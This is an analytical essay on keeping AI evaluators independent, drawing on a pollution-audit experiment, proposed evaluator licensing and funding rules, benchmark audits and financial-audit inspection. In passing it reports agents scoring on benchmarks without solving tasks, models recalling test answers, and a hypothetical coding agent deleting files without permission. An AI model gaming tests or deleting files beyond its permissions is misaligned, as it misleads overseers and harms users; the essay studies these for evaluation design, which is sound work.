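3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
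4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old rules. These are some of the results:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne-particle readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
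| Airborne-particle readings just below the legal limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| False passes, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The rate of false passes is the share of readings that met the standard in the audits minus the share that met it when the colleges measured. The audit readings clustered just below the limit because many auditors were inventing results that would attract no attention. The new rules removed about four-fifths of the false passes, though some auditors evidently kept making up readings.

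Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The new rules therefore didn't work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at factories under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties mostly for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

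The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honest reporting. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Honest audits also change behaviour only if somebody is likely to act on them, and many AI evaluators' reports have no legal consequences.

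### What the experiment leaves unknown

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, the central fund, the repeat readings and the higher fee as one package, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Accuracy pay began a year later, and the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules jumped then. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, but something else could have changed at the same time.

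The researchers argue that the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on each other. If a fund pays more but nobody checks the work, auditors can keep the extra money and still invent readings. If the factory chooses its auditor, auditors known for leniency still get work. A randomly assigned auditor can't do a proper audit if the fee doesn't cover its cost. An AI company that adopted only the central fund therefore couldn't assume it would get Gujarat's results.

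The checks may also be less of a deterrent in AI evaluation, because evaluators have fewer clients. If each report has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies reports on ten factories has an 89% chance of facing at least one recheck. An evaluator who falsifies reports on three AI companies would have only a 49% chance.

A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a safety evaluation. A second team could rerun a fifth of the tasks in the repair test and compare the pass rates. It would have more trouble checking a judgement that a company's safeguards are adequate, because two competent evaluators might honestly disagree. Paying evaluators for accuracy would then reward them for agreeing with the second team, whether or not that team was right.

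The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory against costs of $1,300, but call these figures far from definitive. The main lesson for AI evaluation is that the same people can report more honestly when their income no longer depends on pleasing the company.

### Rules about money

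A company has power over an evaluator when it can hire a different one instead. A pooled fund removes this power if companies must pay into it whatever the evaluators report. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed that each leading AI company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company spending $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one spending $100 billion would pay $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund.

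If the fund were voluntary, a company could stop contributing after a harsh report. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta can't take back the initial $130 million it put into a trust, but the board relies on Meta for further money. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to make companies pay. They point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which since 1992 has charged drug companies for reviewing their products.

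A fund could also pay for things that evaluators now accept as gifts. For example, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR tokens to run their models. If the fund bought the tokens, METR would depend less on these companies.

Paying evaluators from a pooled fund does little good if the company still picks the evaluator, because lenient evaluators will get more of the work, so somebody else has to choose. Gujarat's random assignment was practical because dozens of firms could do the same job. An AI audit might need experts in biology or computer security, so the fund would have to find qualified evaluators first and then choose among them, perhaps at random.

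Assigning a different evaluator each year would waste much of what the previous one had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to get to know a client. Koivula and Tlaie suggest replacing evaluators after a set period. The two suggestions can work together if the period is fixed in advance, since the company then has no say in whether an evaluator stays.

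An evaluator might also sell other services to a company it audits. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise forbid IVOs to sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. This would prevent a conflict like Arthur Andersen's at Enron, but it wouldn't cover every business tie. For example, Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses, which isn't advice to Anthropic. To cover such ties, a ban would also have to include income from selling a company's products.

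### Rules about people, access and publication

Individual evaluators who own shares in a company have a reason to protect it, even if their employer has no such reason. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum operating conditions, known as AEF-1, people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it, according to Kalkar and colleagues. This rule doesn't cover staff who hope to work for the company later. To reduce this problem, Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for staff who move between evaluators and the companies they evaluate, in either direction.

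A company can also reward friendly evaluators with access to its next model. It loses that power if evaluators have a right to access on terms that neither side can change after an unwelcome finding. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends written terms that last several years and cover renewal. The study found no public record of how long Kenya's access lasted in one joint test of AI agents, or of whether Kenya could renew it.

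*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is hard to predict every form of access an evaluator will need. An agreement therefore needs a procedure for new requests as well as a list of agreed access. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR needed the messages between agents, which an evaluator expecting an ordinary hacking test might not have thought to request.

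European regulators may get much deeper access than private evaluators usually do. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, describes draft EU rules on how the European Commission may evaluate general-purpose models. The rules would let the Commission examine a model's weights and the computers that run it, and would give it every level of access that the company's own employees have. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves room for companies to decide when an assessment is appropriate.

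Giving the evaluator a right to publish stops the company from controlling the report, provided the company can remove real secrets but not conclusions it dislikes. The evaluator should also record every change the company requests, so that an inspector can see whether the changes favour one side.

Finally, a company might threaten to sue an evaluator. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a joint Stanford, MIT and Princeton workshop called for legal protection for outside evaluators, often known as a safe harbour. Brundage and colleagues would offer it only to evaluators who act in good faith and follow established practice. A US discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would go further and protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That might leave people harmed by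 a careless evaluation with nobody to sue, so the narrower protection Brundage and colleagues propose is better.

Even when evaluators are protected from lawsuits, a company can still retaliate in other ways, such as by complaining to their funders. Koivula and Tlaie propose giving evaluators a protected channel for reporting interference and penalising companies that retaliate.

### Minimum conditions and levels of assurance

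Evaluators could adopt many of these rules without waiting for a law. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes AEF-1 as a standard on evaluators' independence, access and transparency, and says METR's staff contributed to it. A shared standard gives evaluators some bargaining power. An AI company can turn to a less demanding rival if one evaluator insists on more time, but not if all the credible evaluators insist on the same terms.

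A voluntary standard is weakest when an evaluator badly wants the work. But if it requires evaluators to disclose poor terms, it is useful even when they can't get the conditions they want. SecureBio and Apollo both disclosed such terms.

Readers also need to know how deeply an evaluator looked. "We found no serious problems" can follow a week of sending questions to a model or a year of searching the company's records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible:

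| Level | What it offers | When it could apply |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Now, as a baseline for leading AI systems |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the whole company | Soon, for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider range of systems, processes and risks | After further research |
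| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | After further research |

In the repair test, an auditor at a low level might accept the company's statement that it never trained on the 190 hidden tasks, while an auditor at a higher level would search the training data for them. Both could report no sign of contamination, but the second report would be much stronger evidence.

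The levels measure how much an audit can establish, not how safe a system is. A dangerous system could receive a very thorough audit. A company might advertise "AAL-2" as though it were a safety grade, so the auditor should always state the audit's conclusion next to the level.

### One audit from fee to public statement

Kalkar and colleagues combine most of these rules in one design for IVOs. Suppose, for example, that the law requires a company to have its coding agent verified before selling a new version.

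The company pays a fee in advance, based on the evaluation's likely workload. The money goes to a fund administrator, which is part of the body that licenses IVOs but has its own governors, and neither AI companies nor IVOs take part in governing it. The administrator keeps a reserve for retests and disputed findings, and neither the company nor the original IVO can block its use. The rest pays for evaluations, the development of shared methods, public reports and running costs.

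Licensed IVOs then bid for the job. Each submits a plan that specifies the version of the agent, its intended use, the people it could affect, the tests and the evidence required. A committee first rejects bids with inadequate methods, security or staff, and then compares the prices of the rest. The company may object that the chosen IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks the right expertise, but it can't pick its own IVO.

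The winning plan includes checking whether the agent deletes files without permission. The IVO asks for six months of incident records, and the company offers a summary instead. If they can't agree, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision on whether the summary is enough. If the company no longer has the records, the IVO says in its report that it couldn't assess this point, so the company can't get a pass by withholding evidence.

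The IVO is paid in stages, for example when it finishes collecting data and when it submits its report. It earns the same amount whether or not it finds a fault. The administrator checks that the IVO used qualified staff and followed its plan, but doesn't need to see the findings.

Suppose the IVO finds that the agent deleted files without permission in 3 of 300 sessions. The company can correct the fault, and the IVO then tests the agent again and checks that the correction hasn't caused new problems. If the company disputes the finding, the administrator uses the reserve to pay another IVO for a second opinion. If the two sides still disagree, their disagreement stays in the record.

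The company and the licensing body get the full report, and so does a regulator or court if the company has to make corrections. A bank that uses the agent gets the findings relevant to its own use. Bodies that set standards get anonymous summaries of many evaluations. The public gets a short statement of what the evaluation covered, the overall result and its limits.

The public statement might not mention the 3 sessions in 300. But the licensing body could compare the statement with the full report, so softening the public wording would be riskier for an IVO than it is for an evaluator today. Readers would have to trust the licensing body to make that comparison.

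Under this design, an IVO that wants more work would try to please the administrator instead of the company. That is an improvement if the administrator rewards accurate work, but not if it rewards cheap or uncontroversial work. Kalkar and colleagues would base future assignments partly on inspections of each IVO's earlier evaluations.

Nobody has tested the full design, and many of the bodies it needs don't exist yet. Its authors belong to organisations in the evaluation field, including the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they could gain from a law that creates demand for evaluations. The Gujarat experiment supports the central fund and outside assignment as part of a package, but it provides no evidence on the arbitration authority or the different versions of the report.

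### What the law requires

The laws and proposals of 2026 contain only some of these protections. The entries for the American laws and bills come from a comparison that Kalkar and colleagues made in October:

| Measure | Who must have an audit | Rules for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted | Nobody | A state agency can designate IVOs that show expertise, independence and documented methods |
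| California AB 1405, enacted | Nobody; the law applies to auditors | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted | Large developers of the most advanced AI, every year from 2028 | Auditors must be competent and financially independent of these companies |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted | Nobody; the state runs a voluntary pilot | The state can select up to five IVOs |
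| FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in the US Congress | Very large developers of the most advanced AI, twice a year | The Department of Commerce would license IVOs |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies covered by the code, in the situations it lists | Evaluators should have "appropriate" access |
| White House accord, voluntary | Nobody by law; six companies agreed to outside auditing | No licensing system |

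Illinois is the only American state in the table with a law that requires AI companies to have audits, and those audits cover only catastrophic risks. Much will depend on what "financially independent" means in that law. If it only bars the auditor from owning shares in the company, the company could still choose the auditor and pay its fees. If it also bars fees from the company, someone else will have to pay the auditor.

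In the comparison by Kalkar and colleagues, the main provisions listed for American measures include no pooled fund, no assignment of auditors by an outside body and no duty to publish findings. American lawmakers have concentrated on who may call themselves an evaluator. A licence can exclude incompetent evaluators but, as with Gujarat's certified auditors, it doesn't stop a company from looking for the most lenient of the competent ones.

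Connecticut's law shows how a voluntary system could make this problem worse. A company that passes verification can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which gives it a financial reason to want a favourable assessment. If companies can choose among the state's five IVOs, they could favour the most lenient one. The state could prevent this by assigning an IVO to each company.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Kalkar and colleagues regard it as an endorsement of self-regulation that could devalue independent verification. A company that has publicly promised to have an auditor will find it harder to refuse one, but without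 a legal duty it can still set the terms of the audit.

Koivula and Tlaie note that the Code of Practice accompanying the EU AI Act sets out when independent assessments are necessary. The draft rules on the European Commission's own evaluations may protect the public more than the code does, because the Commission doesn't need a company's goodwill or fees.

### Objections to the rules

Every outsider who sees a model's weights or security plans is another person who might leak them. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers. An AI company could let a few members of the audit team read sensitive records on its premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Kalkar and colleagues add background checks, controlled computer environments and the loss of an IVO's licence for mishandling information.

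Charnock and colleagues warn that precautions such as escorts and staff vetting can make a review slower and more expensive, and that a company with too much control over an evaluator's notes can undermine the evaluator's independence. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how much protection is right. The case for restricting access is strongest for model weights, which a thief could use immediately, and much weaker for old incident records. An evaluator's access should therefore depend on the harm that a leak would do.

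Kalkar and colleagues accept that qualified evaluators are scarce and that many have close ties to the leading companies. Rules restricting shareholdings and previous jobs at those companies would exclude some of the few who exist. But a narrow audit requirement might not need many people. If six companies each had two audits a year, and each audit took eight people three months, the work would fill 24 full-time jobs, not counting support staff.

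Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to examine risky uses of AI in ordinary businesses as well as the most advanced models. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of their business. A requirement this broad would need far more evaluators than there are now, even if only a small share of those uses needed an audit. The shortage is therefore a good reason to start with the largest developers and add other companies as evaluators gain experience, but it doesn't justify letting companies choose their own evaluators in the meantime.

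Once the law says what an audit must contain, evaluators might check only the required items and investigate nothing else. Gujarat's auditors filled in a standard form, often with invented numbers. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their methods and change an audit's scope when they find something unexpected.

The design by Kalkar and colleagues is less flexible, because an IVO's payment depends on following an approved plan. The IVO may explore beyond the plan if it reports those findings separately, but the licensing body has to review any change in scope or budget. In the repair test, an evaluator that noticed two agents exchanging messages might have to wait for permission to find out why. A better contract would set aside some of the time and money, perhaps a fifth, for unplanned work that the evaluator could do without approval.

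**Political control.** A government that licenses evaluators could use licences to reward its allies or silence its critics. An Ohio bill would let the state's attorney general license IVOs and revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Both grounds are reasonable, but they leave room for judgement, and the attorney general is an elected politician.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a non-profit could do the licensing, as ABET does when it accredits American engineering degrees. Brundage and colleagues prefer a non-profit whose standards need government approval. Either would give politicians less direct control over individual licences, though someone would still have to appoint the board. Fixed terms, published reasons and a right of appeal would make interference easier to notice. Kalkar and colleagues concede that political and ideological bias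 is harder to detect than a financial interest, and they have no tested way to prevent it.

**Protection for established firms.** A licence can keep out new evaluators as well as bad ones. Koivula and Tlaie would require evaluators to have a record of testing AI systems, which a new organisation can't have. If Connecticut made its limit of five IVOs permanent, a better organisation couldn't join until one of the five left. Strict security requirements also favour large consulting firms, which are more likely to sell other services to AI companies.

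Kalkar and colleagues would adjust the requirements to an evaluator's size, license it for particular kinds of work and spend part of the fund on newcomers. A small group of database experts could then evaluate database repairs without showing that it can also assess biological risks. New AI companies need similar protection, since a fixed fee that a large developer would hardly notice could stop a small one from releasing a product. A sliding scale would help, as long as the evaluator's pay doesn't fall with the company's fee. In Gujarat, auditors who earned less than a proper audit cost had a reason to skip the measurements.

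## Who checks the evaluators

In the design by Kalkar and colleagues, a licensing body would catch an IVO that softened its public statement. Somebody would then have to check the licensing body. Many of the American bills on IVOs note that no standards or authorities yet exist for assessing the IVOs themselves. A sceptic could argue that creating such an authority wouldn't help:

1. An evaluator deserves trust only if a trustworthy body has checked it.
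2. Any body that checks an evaluator is itself an evaluator.
3. That body therefore needs a trustworthy checker too, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of checks.
5. No evaluator, therefore, ever deserves trust.

### Ways out of the regress

The Roman poet Juvenal made a version of this argument when he asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) accepts that an endless chain of corrupt guardians is possible but denies that it is inevitable.

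**Mutual monitoring.** Three guards are enough to protect a treasure and check each other without an endless series of guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Hurwicz adds the condition that being watched must actually make a guard honest. Three AI evaluators could form a similar circle by rerunning each other's tests.

Having evaluators check each other fails if they go easy on one another or if the same pressure affects them all. Suppose three evaluators review a report, and each has a 30% chance of missing a softened finding. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if they share a funder who persuades them all to keep quiet in one case out of five, the chance that none of them reports it rises to about 22%. Adding more evaluators with the same funder can't bring that chance below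 20%.

**Honest or ambitious people.** Hurwicz believes that some people, whom he calls intervenors, have the ethics to refuse corruption and the power to stop it in others. He also describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors. Higher officials ended this with a sting operation, which advanced their careers. Both replies reject the premise that only a checked body deserves trust. However, outsiders can't easily identify an intervenor, and ambition helps only when people gain more from exposing a fault than from hiding it.

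A system may need days to find a mathematical proof that a small program can then check. The person who runs that program needs no special judgement, which is a reason to reject the premise that every checker is an evaluator who needs the same trust. However, no such program exists for checking whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

If anyone can repeat a test, readers don't have to trust any particular checker, because anyone who repeats it could expose a false result. This safeguard fails when nobody has the access or the motive to repeat the work, as is usually the case in AI. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection.

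The sceptic's conclusion follows only if trust requires certainty. A buyer or a regulator only needs it to be harder to get away with a false result, which these replies achieve.

### Errors that audits have found in benchmarks

Many audits of AI benchmarks rely on cheap checks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers three topics:

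- **Task validity:** a system can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.
- **Outcome validity:** the grader gives credit if and only if the system solved the task.
- **Reporting:** the benchmark's makers explain its limits and how to interpret the scores.

The researchers collected 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won awards at academic conferences. From those with public code, they chose ten popular ones that together covered all the main abilities of agents. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting.

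One of the ten, τ-bench, tests customer-service agents and includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned only empty answers got credit for refusing these requests and scored 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any jobs. The researchers didn't choose the ten benchmarks at random, so these results don't show that 70% of all benchmarks are flawed. Obscure benchmarks could be worse, since fewer people have examined them.

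OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the grader required details that the task description didn't mention, and in 18.8% it tested for extra features. One grader, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", which a programmer could only have guessed.

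The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. It amounts to 82 faulty tasks, so if the 362 tasks outside that group were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty. That is still above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later in 2026 it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Both percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, unlike SWE-bench Verified's, so SWE-bench Verified isn't necessarily the worst of the three even though its percentage is the highest. The figures also come from different kinds of review, and a small error in a mathematics problem may not have changed any system's score.

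### When a company declares its own test broken

OpenAI had a stake in the verdict on SWE-bench Verified. It had released the benchmark in August 2024 (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024) and used it to advertise its models. By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no system could score more than 83.6% without cheating, so the faults could explain the slowdown. But a company whose scores have stopped rising also benefits if people blame the test.

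The evidence is nevertheless fairly strong, because anyone can look up the faulty tasks OpenAI describes. OpenAI also published evidence against its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning referred to a later version of the software it was repairing. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could recall details of some original repairs. Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

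OpenAI's choice of tasks to audit is a greater concern. An audit of the tasks that a model fails will find graders that reject good work but miss many that accept bad work. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct fix. According to the same research, faulty grading put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard entries in the wrong position.

Auditing only the tasks that one company failed can also change a ranking unfairly. Suppose companies A and B each solve 133 of the 190 repair tasks, or 70%. A asks for an audit of the tasks it failed, and the auditor removes ten faulty ones, all of which B passed. A's score rises to 73.9% and B's falls to 68.3%. Every correction was justified, but the test may still contain ten faulty tasks that A passed and B failed.

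Companies should still be able to report faults in a test, since they often know its details better than anyone. But someone whose systems aren't in the ranking should decide which tasks to remove, after examining a random sample that includes tasks the systems passed.

The evaluator should also announce in advance what would lead it to retire a benchmark, for example if more than 10% of a random sample of items turned out to be faulty, or if several models could recite the answers. A company would then find it harder to have a test withdrawn just because its systems had stopped doing well on it. Before retiring a test, the evaluator should run a few systems on both the old test and its replacement, so that readers can compare later scores with earlier ones.

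### Testing an evaluator on a known fault

A proficiency test can show whether an evaluator's staff are able to find a dangerous fault and will report it, which an audit of a benchmark doesn't show. In medicine, an organiser sends laboratories samples whose contents it knows, then compares their reports with those contents. The test is blind if the laboratories can't tell the samples from those of real patients.

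AI evaluators could be tested with something similar to the sting operation that Hurwicz describes. An organiser could prepare a coding agent that deletes files without permission in 2% of sessions, and a cooperating company would submit it to several evaluators as ordinary work. An evaluator that never noticed the deletions would need better methods, but one that recorded them in its notes and left them out of its report would have a more serious problem.

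The organiser would need many such tests to judge a single evaluator. If an evaluator found seven of ten planted faults, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Ten evaluators with the same result would narrow the range to about 60% to 79%, but only for the group as a whole. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, and an evaluator that recognised the test might work more carefully than usual.

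A second team can check an evaluation by repeating it, without an artificial fault. In Gujarat, repeat readings were among the reforms that together made pollution auditors more honest. For the repair test, the second team could start by marking the saved repairs again, which is the cheapest part of the work. If the evaluator had falsely passed 19 of the 190 repairs, a random sample of 38 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of those 19. The second team should have a different funder and shouldn't see the original marks until it has finished.

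Marking saved repairs again won't reveal a badly run test, so the second team also needs the transcripts and settings. For example, Epoch AI's documentation for SWE-bench Verified includes the full prompt and explains that Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 tasks, because 16 don't run reliably on its computers. Epoch AI calculates that leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and probably changes it by far less. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, so readers comparing the two organisations' scores need to know that the task sets differ.

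Publishing transcripts would let people with no connection to the evaluator look for cheating and grading errors. But transcripts contain the questions, so an evaluator with a held-out set can publish them only for retired tasks.

### How the United States inspects financial auditors

The longest-running checks on evaluators are in finance. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that the US Congress created, inspects the firms that audit public companies. It visits the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

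| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These rates don't measure the quality of all of a firm's audits. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), inspectors reviewed 64 EY audits, choosing 48 because they seemed risky, 12 at random and 4 for a special team that studies current problems. All three deficient audits were among the 48 that seemed risky. None of the 12 random ones was deficient, but with so few, the deficiency rate across all of EY's audits could still be as high as 22%. The PCAOB also warns that its results aren't necessarily comparable between firms or years.

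A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the auditing profession, points out that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That is somewhat reassuring, but the PCAOB's inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong, because they see only the auditor's files and the company's public statements.

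The sharp fall in 2025 could mean that the firms improved or that the inspector became more lenient. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, suspects leniency in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), though he acknowledges that this is speculative. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget. If the earlier trend had continued, the four biggest firms' combined rate would have been 14 to 17%, not 8%. The PCAOB had published a study to explain the previous year's improvement but offered no explanation this time.

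Chance is an unlikely explanation, since Kramer puts the odds of so large a fall for the four firms at 1 in 14,000. The PCAOB also used the same mix of selection methods at EY in 2024 and 2025, choosing 48 risky audits, 12 random ones and 4 for the special team each year. But the inspectors may have chosen different kinds of risky audit. *Our commitment to audit quality* (EY, 2025) also reports an earlier sharp change in EY's rate, which rose from 21% in 2021 to 46% in 2022.

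The PCAOB still found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026), so it hadn't stopped finding faults in general. It may still have been lenient towards the biggest firms, as Kramer suspects. In Canada, a separate inspector found significant problems in 23% of audit files in 2025, compared with 24% the year before (CPAB, 2026). Canadian auditors therefore showed no similar leap, but the inspector covers different firms and may use different standards.

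Outsiders can't settle the question because US law keeps most of the inspection process confidential. A firm can challenge a draft finding before the PCAOB's board and then ask the SEC to review it, and the public may never learn what the draft contained. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls also stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Kramer suggests that the audited companies ask their auditors for the drafts, and that Congress investigate.

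An inspector of AI evaluators could avoid some of this uncertainty by publishing the results for randomly chosen evaluations separately, keeping its drafts, and letting another body repeat a few of its inspections each year. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that the PCAOB's chair plans to focus less on individual files and more on firms' systems of quality control. Such systems matter, but an inspector of AI evaluators should also examine individual evaluations, because it can't tell from an evaluator's procedures alone whether staff followed them.

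### Checking a test that has to stay secret

PeerBench's validators would publish a hash, or fingerprint, of each question before a test and reveal some of the questions afterwards. This is called a hash commitment, and the repair test's evaluator could make one as follows:

1. The evaluator puts each task in a file with its checks, its correct answer and a long random number.
2. A standard program calculates each file's fingerprint.
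3. Before testing any system, the evaluator publishes all 190 fingerprints on a website that it doesn't control.
4. The evaluator runs the tests and publishes the scores.
5. When it retires 40 tasks, it releases those 40 files, including the random numbers.
6. Anyone can calculate the fingerprints again and compare them with the published ones.

Without the random number, a company that suspected the evaluator of using a particular public fault report could try likely versions of the file until one matched a fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common fingerprinting method, an altered file has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching the original fingerprint.

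Suppose a client's system fails ten tasks and the evaluator secretly replaces them with easier ones. The new files won't match the published fingerprints. If the evaluator drops the ten tasks instead, ten fingerprints will remain without a file. Outsiders will notice either change only if the evaluator eventually releases every task, or if something outside its control, such as a public lottery draw, determines which tasks it releases. The evaluator must also say in advance which fingerprints belong to which test. Otherwise, it could prepare several versions and later reveal the one that suited its client.

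The commitment doesn't show that the test was good. A grader that requires a function name the task never mentioned can still have a valid fingerprint, and so can a test made up entirely of tasks that suit one company.

A matching fingerprint also doesn't show who has seen the questions. If the evaluator emails all 190 files to a favoured company the day before the test, the files don't change, so every fingerprint still matches. Even if Epoch AI had published fingerprints for every FrontierMath problem, they wouldn't have shown that OpenAI had access. A record of everyone who received a copy would help, but the evaluator could leave a name out.

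An evaluator that lets outside experts read the tasks in confidence has to decide how many to admit. Suppose each reader has a 50% chance of noticing a particular fault and a 2% chance of leaking the tasks. Two readers have a 75% chance of finding the fault and a 4% chance of causing a leak. With five readers, the figures are 97% and almost 10%. Two or three readers are probably enough for an ordinary leaderboard. A test used to decide whether a company may release a dangerous system may justify five, because an undetected fault could do more harm than having to replace leaked tasks. The readers shouldn't all depend on the same funder, and the evaluator shouldn't choose them alone.
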